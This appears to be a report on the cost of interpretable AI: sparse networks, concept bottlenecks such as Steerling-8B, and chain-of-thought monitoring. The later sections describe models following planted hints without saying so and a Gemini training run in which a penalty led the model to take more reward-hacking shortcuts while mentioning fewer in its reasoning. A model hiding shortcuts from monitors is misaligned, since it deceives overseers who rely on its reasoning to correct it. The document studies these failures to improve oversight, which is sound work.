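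In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network that could replace its hand-written evaluation. The network had about ten million parameters and was trained on positions that Stockfish itself had evaluated by searching ahead. In 60,000 fast games against the version with the hand-written evaluation, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 93 Elo points with a margin of error of about 2. In another 40,000 games, with more time and eight processor threads for each side, the gain was 89 points. The program played better with the network even though each evaluation took longer and it could therefore examine fewer positions.

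A difference of 93 points corresponds to an expected score of 63%. This comparison is a fairer test of a readable model than most, because the developers had spent more than a decade refining the hand-written evaluation and testing their changes over huge numbers of games. A better readable evaluation might still exist, but nobody had found one. The developers kept the old code for some positions at first, then removed it entirely in Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024.

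## Language models built to be interpretable, and what they cost

People could read Stockfish's old evaluation function because it was written by hand. Nobody can write a language model by hand, so developers who want a readable one have to restrict the network during training, much as a bank limits a model to a scorecard. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models this way and reported the drawbacks.

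A network in superposition stores more concepts than it has neurons. This makes it hard to read, but lets it do the work of a much wider network in which each neuron represents one concept. A developer who wants one concept per neuron needs that wider network, which could take much more computation to train and run.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) reproduced this compression on a small scale. They took a layer of 8,192 mostly single-purpose neurons from a language model they had trained, and taught a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to produce the same outputs. About 80% of the activity associated with each original neuron was spread across about 20 new ones, and each new neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 originals. One new neuron helped predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". So compression can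 produce superposition, but the experiment doesn't show how much superposition a large commercial model contains. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job suggests that large models may mix concepts less than this small layer did.

### Setting most weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models trained on Python code at OpenAI. The models resembled GPT-2 but added weight sparsity, which forces most of a network's connection weights to be exactly zero. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero. If a matrix contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 and may keep two weights, it keeps 0.9 and −0.7. The other two can become nonzero again if later training steps make them large enough. Training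 starts with all the weights in use and gradually reduces the number allowed. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to just a few places.

To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it alone. They gave every node (a neuron, or a single channel that a layer reads or writes) an on-off switch, and trained the switches to keep the task's loss low with as few nodes as possible. Switched-off nodes stay at their average activation, so they carry no information about the current input. The researchers usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, or about an 86% probability for the right answer. The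 remaining nodes and their connections are the circuit for that task.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The circuits were also necessary for the task, since performance collapsed when the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model.

### How the model closes a quotation

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit for choosing the matching closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full.

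In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, a later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. The copied value makes a closing mark of the same type more likely.

The circuit explains one behaviour completely, but not everything its parts do. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

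A second circuit shows why such detail is useful. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 200 tokens they give only 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The explanation predicted errors on inputs outside the original task, which is good evidence that it was faithful.

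The researchers analysed three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took roughly a day of work. Even among these, the bracket circuit was much messier than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out some less important parts, which have another 1,217 connections.

### Why more zeros help

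Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but raises its loss. Gao and colleagues were able to reduce both circuit size and loss by making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

A layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons has 10,000 possible connections. If it may use only 1,000 of them, each neuron has ten inputs on average. If the layer instead has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons but still only 1,000 connections, each neuron has one input on average. Each neuron is then likely to compute something simpler, and a circuit can leave out more of the neurons.

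The wider layer can also do more, because training determines which connections are used as well as how strong they are. Specifying which 1,000 of 10,000 connections are in use takes about 4,700 bits, while specifying 1,000 out of a million takes about 11,400. The extra zero weights therefore add flexibility, even though they take no part in the calculation.

### What the zeros cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run, even though zero weights should in principle need none. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion in its more flexible units. A network with scattered nonzero weights either wastes the fast units on zeros or has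 to use the slow ones. Training is also inefficient because the program still calculates updates for the weights it has set to zero, and many neurons end up never being active.

Better software could reduce this inefficiency, but the researchers think the hardware problem is fundamental. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space for the wiring that brings each weight to the right place. They conclude that their method will not produce interpretable frontier models or fully explain existing ones. They already had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

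Most of the weights in sparse models still lack a short explanation. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated test in which a language model writes a brief account of when a weight matters, then checks it on new text. In two sparse models, 17–35% of nonzero weights counted as interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two ordinary models. Sparsity makes a large difference, but finding small circuits for selected tasks does not make the whole model readable.

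Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead of replacing them. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. This approach could let a company keep its efficient model. But the sparse model would be a surrogate, and someone would have to check that it is faithful to the ordinary model on the inputs that matter.

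### Sending predictions through named concepts

The neurons in a sparse network have to be labelled after training, whereas a concept bottleneck model is trained to make predictions from features that people have already named. In the original version, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one part of the network predicts the concepts from the input, and another predicts the outcome from the concepts alone. A bank could train the first part to recognise "unstable income" and "heavy debt" in an applicant's statements, and the second to add up a weighted score. A loan officer could then see how much each concept contributed to the score and correct any that the network got wrong.

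The bank would need training records labelled with the concepts, and its list of concepts would leave some things out. Training can sometimes recover the accuracy lost to these omissions by giving the concepts incorrect values. Suppose savings help to predict repayment but are not on the list. "Unstable income" can take any value between 0 and 1. For applicants whose income is perfectly steady, training might set it to 0.1 if they have savings and 0.3 if they don't. The predictions improve, but some applicants now get an explanation that wrongly describes their income as less stable than other people's. Researchers call this concept leakage. Because of it, high accuracy is not evidence that a flexible bottleneck uses its concepts correctly.

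Developers can reduce leakage by feeding the true concept values to the second part of the network during training. They can also add an unnamed channel for information missing from the concept list, so that the model doesn't have to encode it in the named concepts. Part of the explanation is then unnamed, and someone has to measure how large that part is.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, which develops interpretable models, used both remedies in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that it trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order.

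To build a list of concepts, the team first had a language model tag 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. Software then grouped similar tags and merged duplicates, leaving 33,732 labels, mostly for subjects but with a few for things such as tone. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters then labelled the training text. By the usual rules of thumb, this labelling took about 2% as much computation as training Steerling.

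Just before the output layer, Steerling splits its internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, and $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed features that the model learned during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. For any token, the model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed features. The output layer is linear, so the score $\ell_y$ of a possible output token $y$ splits in the same way:

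$$\ell_y = w_y\cdot\hat{k} \;+\; w_y\cdot\hat{u} \;+\; w_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

$w_y$ is the list of output-layer weights for that token. If the word "guilty" has a score of 5, the named concepts might contribute 2, the unnamed features 2.5 and the residual 0.5. The 2 points divide further among individual concepts, such as criminal trials.

Madsen and colleagues stress that this split is exact, which follows from defining $\varepsilon$ as the remainder. Choosing 32 random directions and calling them concepts would also give an exact split. Whether the split is informative depends on how large the named part is and whether the names are right.

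The split also explains only the last step. The concept module has about 4% of the parameters, and the other 96%, which compute $h$, remain opaque. A user can learn that "criminal trials" raised the score for "guilty", but not how the model identified the text as being about a criminal trial. The researchers say they don't claim to have made the whole model understandable.

Masked training also helps when measuring how much a word in the prompt mattered, which one can do by replacing the word with a mask. An ordinary language model was never trained on masked words, so its response may be meaningless, like a forest's prediction for an applicant who could not exist. Steerling's response is more likely to be meaningful because masks were used throughout its training.

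### Whether the cost grows with scale

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept module hurts performance more as models grow. They trained small diffusion models and small conventional models, with and without the module, across three orders of magnitude of computation. For each amount of computation $C$, they found the model size with the lowest loss $\mathcal{L}$, then fitted the curve $\mathcal{L} = aC^{\alpha}$. The module changed $\alpha$ from −0.060 to −0.070 in conventional models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. They call this a small, fixed offset and conclude that interpretability does not hurt performance more as models grow.

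Taken literally, the result is better than that. A more negative exponent means that the loss falls faster, so models with concepts would eventually overtake models without them. The researchers give a less exciting explanation for the steeper curve. The list of concepts was the same length for every model, so the module made up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million, and the smallest models did unusually badly. The experiments are reasonable evidence that the handicap shrinks as models grow relative to their list of concepts. But a developer cannot work out from a change in an exponent how much extra computation to buy. When the team fitted a more flexible curve to the small models, the predicted loss for Steerling was 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72.

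The other evidence comes from benchmarks. The table shows average scores on seven tests before instruction tuning (the stage in which a model learns to respond to requests) and on six after it. Most of the other models are older than Steerling, and all of them were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
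| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling as within about 10% of the other models' average. That is roughly right before instruction tuning, when Steerling is 11% below the others' average of 57.8. After instruction tuning, Steerling is 26% below their average and 21 points behind LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters.

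Neither gap isolates the effect of interpretability on scores, because the models also differ in data, training methods and computation. Steerling's first training run also had problems unrelated to its concepts. The program masked too much of the text late in the run, which lowered scores on tests of knowledge, and the data contained too little mathematics and code. A second, shorter run fixed much of these problems. Without the concept module, Steerling might have scored about the same or considerably higher.

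### How much of a prediction the names explain

Guide Labs measures how much of each prediction passes through the concept module with a ratio called concept contribution:

$$\frac{|N|+|U|}{|N|+|U|+|R|}$$

Here $N$, $U$ and $R$ are the amounts that the named concepts, the unnamed features and the residual add to the score. Steerling's average ratio was 0.876 before instruction tuning. The ratio counts the unnamed features as well as the named concepts, so this doesn't mean that concepts people can read explain 88% of each prediction. For example, if the named concepts add 0.5 to a score, the unnamed features 6.5 and the residual 1, the ratio is about 0.88, but the named concepts make up only 6% of the total.

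Contributions can also cancel out. If the named concepts add 4 points, the unnamed features subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the final score is 1. The ratio is 0.89, even though the named and unnamed contributions cancel and the final score comes from the residual. A user would learn more from the signed contribution of the named concepts alone.

Removing the residual would automatically have raised the ratio to 1. The team tried this in a smaller model but kept the residual because removing it reduced capability too much. Their tests therefore show a trade-off between the ratio and capability within this design, however its overall disadvantage changes at larger scales.

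The evidence on whether the labels are accurate is mixed. In one study, people saw lists of words typical of the passages with a given label. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of cases and found 17% of the lists incoherent. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, people rated how well labels fitted the words without knowing where each label came from. Guide Labs' labels scored 3.98 out of 5, labels written by other people scored 3.50, and labels taken from similar but different concepts scored 2.72. These results suggest that the labels describe the text sensibly, but the study did not test how Steerling uses them.

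Madsen and colleagues tested the named concepts in two ways. Each concept makes some output tokens more likely, and a language model rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, so the match was usually good but far from perfect. The researchers also strengthened individual concepts to see whether the text changed accordingly. At first, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. After a second training run taught the model to respond to such changes, its combined score for expressing the concept and writing well rose to 1.15 out of 2. The earlier version had scored about the same when the researchers simply named the concept in the prompt.

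All of these tests come from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in a good result. The company deserves credit for publishing the failures along with the successes, but outsiders should repeat the tests, starting with the one that measures how much of a prediction passes through named concepts alone.

### Features computed from their own numbers

Steerling's concepts appear only at the end of the network. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, instead put a bottleneck before every layer of neurons. The bottleneck replaces the layer's input with a small selection from a very large set of features. People have to label these features afterwards, as they do with a sparse autoencoder. Unlike with a sparse autoencoder, the neurons receive only the selected features, so no other feature can influence them.

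Storing such a large set of features would normally take too much memory. A million features in a network 1,024 channels wide would require about a billion numbers for every layer. Mack and colleagues instead calculate each feature's direction from its number in the list. Feature 6, for example, is 110 in binary. One channel might use the first two digits, which contain an even number of ones, giving a plus sign. Another might use the first and third digits, which contain an odd number of ones, giving a minus sign. If the designers carefully choose which digits each channel uses, any two features point in almost unrelated directions.

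This parity bottleneck still makes training slower. A model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as an ordinary one trained on 3 billion, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long overall. For a model with 205 million parameters, training took about 14 times as long, or 19 times for a version with a deeper hierarchy of features. Mack and colleagues give the range as 8 to 14 times. The multiple may fall as models grow, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

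Interpretability may require more extra computation than this comparison suggests. The larger ordinary model was trained on barely two tokens per parameter, which is very little. A smaller ordinary model trained for longer might have reached the same loss with less computation.

The parity features were not always easier to describe than those of sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary models. In one test, a language model writes descriptions of features and then uses them to predict when each feature is active. The parity features scored about 0.80, while two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.89. But the researchers had to change fewer parity features than autoencoder features to alter the model's predictions on three standard tasks. So the parity features seem to be closer to what the model uses, although they are harder to describe. The attention layers have no bottleneck,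 so a large part of the computation is as opaque as before.

### A model for testing explanations

Korznikov and colleagues built their Sparse Transformer partly to check other interpretability methods. It was trained on short children's stories and has five layers of 8,192 neurons each. In each layer, only the eight most active neurons can affect the output for a given token, so the model uses 40 neurons per token, while the largest Gemma 3 model in inneratom-ai's test needed about 286,000.

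On the same kind of description test, the predictions for these neurons were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. High scores on such tests may be misleading. Mack and colleagues cite a finding that sparse autoencoders score almost as well on randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing, as on trained ones. In a stronger test of the Sparse Transformer, a circuit of at most 50 neurons could keep the probability of the predicted word at 95% or more of its original level for 14 of 15 prompts, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

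Researchers can use these known neurons to test other tools. Such tests show that a tool can reproduce a model's internal state accurately and still misidentify its parts. A sparse autoencoder reproduced a layer's output with an error of only 3.8%, but its features had an average similarity of only 0.47 to the real neurons, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns the layer's whole calculation, reached 0.71.

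The researchers trained 35 versions with different widths and numbers of active neurons, and found that the loss was roughly

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

Here $M$ is the width of the neuron layers relative to the rest of the network, and $K$ is the number of neurons active per layer. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that very sparse models may therefore not have to perform worse.

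The paper does not report how much more computation the Sparse Transformer takes. The ordinary model with the same loss had neuron layers one-eighth as wide. The Sparse Transformer has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the eight most active neurons. Even if it then skips the inactive neurons, its neuron layers need about four times as many multiplications as the ordinary model's. That would be a modest increase for a large model, but nobody knows whether the formula holds for models with more than five layers or for text other than children's stories.

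### Comparing the costs

| Model | Size | Measure of interpretability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller on 20 simple coding tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for training and use |
| Parity bottleneck | 205 million and 1.3 billion parameters | Fewer changes needed to alter a prediction, but less accurate descriptions than for sparse autoencoders | About 8 to 19 times the training computation |
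| Sparse Transformer | Five layers, 256 channels wide | Descriptions correct 87% of the time, against 61% for an ordinary model | Neuron layers 8 times as wide |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | 88% of the output score from named and unnamed features together | Average benchmark score 11% lower before instruction tuning and 26% lower after it, against models with 2 to 16 times the training computation |

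These figures can't show which method offers the best trade-off, because each group measured interpretability differently. One result is a small circuit for closing quotations, while another is a large share of the score from unnamed features. The groups also measured the drawbacks in different units. The first three sets of figures compare models with the same loss, while the last set compares Steerling with models that had different data and much more computation.

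The methods also restrict different amounts of the network. Weight sparsity applies to nearly every connection, the parity bottleneck and the Sparse Transformer do not restrict attention, and Steerling's concept module comes after almost all of the computation. Making more of the network interpretable may carry a larger penalty, although inefficient hardware accounts for part of the weight-sparse figure.

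Guide Labs could fill the largest gap in the table by training the same model on the same text without the concept module. Steerling's main training run took about three weeks on 320 processors.

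## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

A language model can also produce written reasoning without any restriction on its network. Most leading models now write out steps in ordinary language before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Anyone who can see this text can read it without special tools. For most users, it is the closest thing to an explanation of what the model did.

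### Why models write out steps

A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it has to produce the next token. Written steps get around this limit because the model reads its own text back as input. Suppose a model has to start with 3, multiply by 83, add 15, keep the remainder after dividing by 97, and then repeat these steps twice on the result. The three results are 70, 5 and 42. If the model writes down 70, it can look it up when it calculates the 5, but if it has to answer immediately, it must get from 3 to 42 in one pass through its layers.

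In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave eleven models puzzles like this, with and without written steps. Nearly every model solved nearly every kind of puzzle with steps, but the results without them depended on the model. Without steps, OLMo 3 32B's accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 83% at the easiest level to 4% at the hardest. On multiplication puzzles, writing out steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12.

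Developers use reinforcement learning to strengthen a model's habit of writing out its reasoning. The grader usually scores only the answer, so training favours whatever steps lead to correct answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the written reasoning to a network's internal activations. The model learns both because they help it produce good outputs, and the main difference is that people can read the written reasoning. This kind of training doesn't reward the model for mentioning everything that influenced its answer.

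### What the text leaves out

A model produces each token with a pass through billions of parameters, but only the token appears in the text. If the model can reach an answer in a single pass, the steps it writes may only justify that answer. Otherwise, it has to write intermediate results in the text, where a reader can find them.

Dhoot and colleagues tested both cases with multiple-choice science questions. For each model, they picked 60 questions that it got right at least half the time, then added notes around the question that labelled a wrong option as the answer. They counted how often the model switched to that option without acknowledging the notes in its reasoning, and subtracted how often it chose the option when there were no notes. Across the eleven models, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 38 for GPT-5.5.

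They then replaced the wrong answer with a small calculation that led to it. For example, X and D are letters 23 and 3 of the alphabet, counting from zero. Their sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which stands for option C. GPT-5.5's figure fell to 5 points, and most of the others fell to about zero. So the text was a fairly good guide to influences that took several steps to work out, but much less reliable for those that took none. The experiment can't show whether the models failed to do the calculation or were less inclined to follow a hint once they had spelled it out.

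The 38 points for GPT-5.5 also need a caveat, because Dhoot and colleagues don't say whether they had the full text of the reasoning from closed models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left out several closed models because their developers show outsiders only a summary. If Dhoot and colleagues had summaries, some of the omissions may come from the summarising.

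Open models avoid this problem, but their reasoning still leaves things out. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open models six kinds of hint and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The exact rates depend on how the text is classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers.

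How information reaches a model also affects whether its written reasoning acknowledges using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or through a tool that returned the user's emails or notes. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer when the preference came from a tool. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed this gap in seven of them and widened it in four.

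### Training for answers that people can check

OpenAI produced early evidence that ordinary training can make written solutions harder to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

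The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors could do this reliably for solutions written before the training, but became slower and less accurate as training went on. OpenAI said the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions. The decline was steepest on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

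Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a verifier that used about a thousandth as much computation. The verifier learned to give each solution a score $V$ by comparing correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. Its loss for each pair was essentially

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(V_{\text{correct}}-V_{\text{wrong}}\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turned the loan model's score into a probability. The loss is small when the verifier scores the correct solution well above the wrong one, and large when it does the reverse.

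The prover's reward rose with the verifier's score, for correct solutions in its helpful role and for wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions gave the next verifier subtler mistakes to learn from. After several rounds, contractors could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check solutions from before the training, and the model was substantially more accurate than before. It was still less accurate than the model trained for correct answers alone, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

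Part of the tax may come from the choice of reward. Any solution that the verifier scored below average received the same penalty, whether or not it was correct, so training discouraged correct solutions that were hard to follow. But a reward that put correctness first worked less well. The size of the verifier also mattered. With a verifier one-tenth as large, training became unstable, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

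A solution that people can check doesn't have to describe how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting a model reason freely and then write a separate proof for the reader. This might avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to write readable solutions, but people would then check the answer without seeing how the model reached it.

### Readability in later models

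The unintelligible solutions were an extreme result that later commercial models have mostly avoided. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored several leading models on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output). The models did well on both, even on difficult benchmarks.

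Roytburg and colleagues measured readability differently and found some tension between it and accuracy. They showed weaker models a growing portion of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the weaker models could solve the problem. Across 12 open models and about 84,000 reasoning texts, the more accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came 11th for helpfulness. The correlation is weak, though. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the four most accurate models and came first for helpfulness.

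Developers also train models to reason more briefly, because every token costs money. Anwar and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B and had another language model rate its reasoning from 0 to 4, combining legibility and coverage. The ratings fell, though not by much. They then trained the model again with a reward for reasoning that carries information about the output:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

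Here $x$ is the prompt, $z_i$ is the written reasoning, $o_i$ is the output that follows it, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. The texts $z_1$ to $z_n$ come from $n$ attempts at the same prompt, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the output after each of them. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% after the reasoning from each of three other attempts. The average is 35%, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.35)$, or 0.83. If the answer is equally probable after all four texts, the reward is zero, because this reasoning provides no information about the answer. A second term discourages the model from giving familiar wording a new, private meaning.

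| Benchmark | Rating before shortening | Rating after shortening | Share of the lost rating recovered | Share of the token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The retraining preserved or improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME, so the main drawback of the better reasoning texts was some extra length. *CRoS* (2026) likewise reports a training reward that improved both accuracy and the faithfulness of the reasoning. These results make it seem less likely that the legibility tax of 2024 applies generally, although a rating by a language model is weaker evidence than a test on people.

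Standard training stages can also change how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo 3 at several points in its training. When the model followed a planted answer, it failed to acknowledge this in its reasoning about 43% of the time after fine-tuning on written examples, and about 57% of the time after the next stage, which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones. They tested one family of models, so other training procedures may have different effects.

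### The monitorability tax

A developer can also get more readable reasoning by choosing a different model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares small models that reason at length with large ones that reason briefly. It defines monitorability as how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a hint. Across 24 test environments, monitors given the reasoning nearly always did much better than those given only actions and answers.

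OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation differed by a factor of about 100, put them all through reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. It measured capability as the average pass rate on three benchmarks in science, maths and programming. It measured monitorability as the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72.

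A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger network does more calculation for each token, so it can do more of its work without writing it down. But the small model needs more computation overall, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for every token. If a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and one with 20 billion needs 8,000, the smaller model uses 320 trillion operations instead of 200 trillion, or 1.6 times as many. It may also take longer to answer, which OpenAI did not count.

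The developer could instead use that extra computation to let the large model reason for longer, which would make it slightly more capable than the small one. Choosing the small model therefore also gives up a little capability. OpenAI's announcement gives no single figure for the tax, which depends on the models and on how capable they need to be. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the comparison is suggestive but imprecise.

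Results from 2026 give mixed support to the idea that more reasoning makes a model easier to monitor. When Gema and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from medium to high, the share of answers that followed a user's preference without saying so fell by 5 to 12 percentage points. Raising DeepSeek V4 Pro's effort from high to maximum made no clear difference. A developer would have to measure the benefit for each model before paying for the extra reasoning.

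An option that uses less compute is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, and read the reasoning it writes before replying. OpenAI found that this improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. The model generates the extra tokens only when someone wants a closer look.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some researchers have tried to save computation by having models reason without words. Normally, a model converts its internal state into probabilities for the next token, picks a token and reads it back in. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state back in as a list of numbers (a vector) and produces words only for the answer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold about 65,000. The model also doesn't have to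 choose one word while several continuations are still possible.

In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta trained GPT-2 to reason this way, using a method they called Coconut. On a logic test that required planning, the model was right 97% of the time and took about 14 steps, counting both vectors and tokens. With written reasoning, it was right 77.5% of the time and took about 49 steps. On grade-school maths, Coconut took about 8 steps instead of 25, but its accuracy was 34% instead of 43%. The method can save steps, but its effect on accuracy depended on the task, and both tests used a small, old model.

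If a model reasons entirely in vectors, it leaves no written reasoning to read. To find out what the model was doing, readers would have to interpret the vectors with imperfect tools such as sparse autoencoders. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls for research into how much readability such designs would lose, and into hybrids that keep part of the reasoning in words.

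Latent reasoning still seems to be mostly a research technique. Gema and colleagues tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, and all of them write their reasoning in words. For closed models, outsiders depend largely on what developers say. OpenAI described GPT-5 Thinking as writing an explicit chain of thought, and Google's published account of its training in 2026 is also about reasoning in words.

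### Google's accidental penalty

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

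*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common during the run. If all these figures refer to the same kind of event, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. The number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought its behaviour was improving.

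The penalty made text about shortcuts less likely, but a successful shortcut still earned a high score, so the text changed more than the behaviour did. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the run was small and not part of any production model. Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

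Further training can partly repair this kind of damage. Anwar and colleagues started with a small coding model that had learned, under pressure from a monitor, to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning. Training with the reward for informative reasoning raised the share of shortcuts the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model to write equally long reasoning without that reward raised the catch rate to only 3.9%. The reward doesn't depend on whether the text admits to anything bad, so the model gains nothing by leaving an admission out.

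## When giving up performance for an explanation is justified

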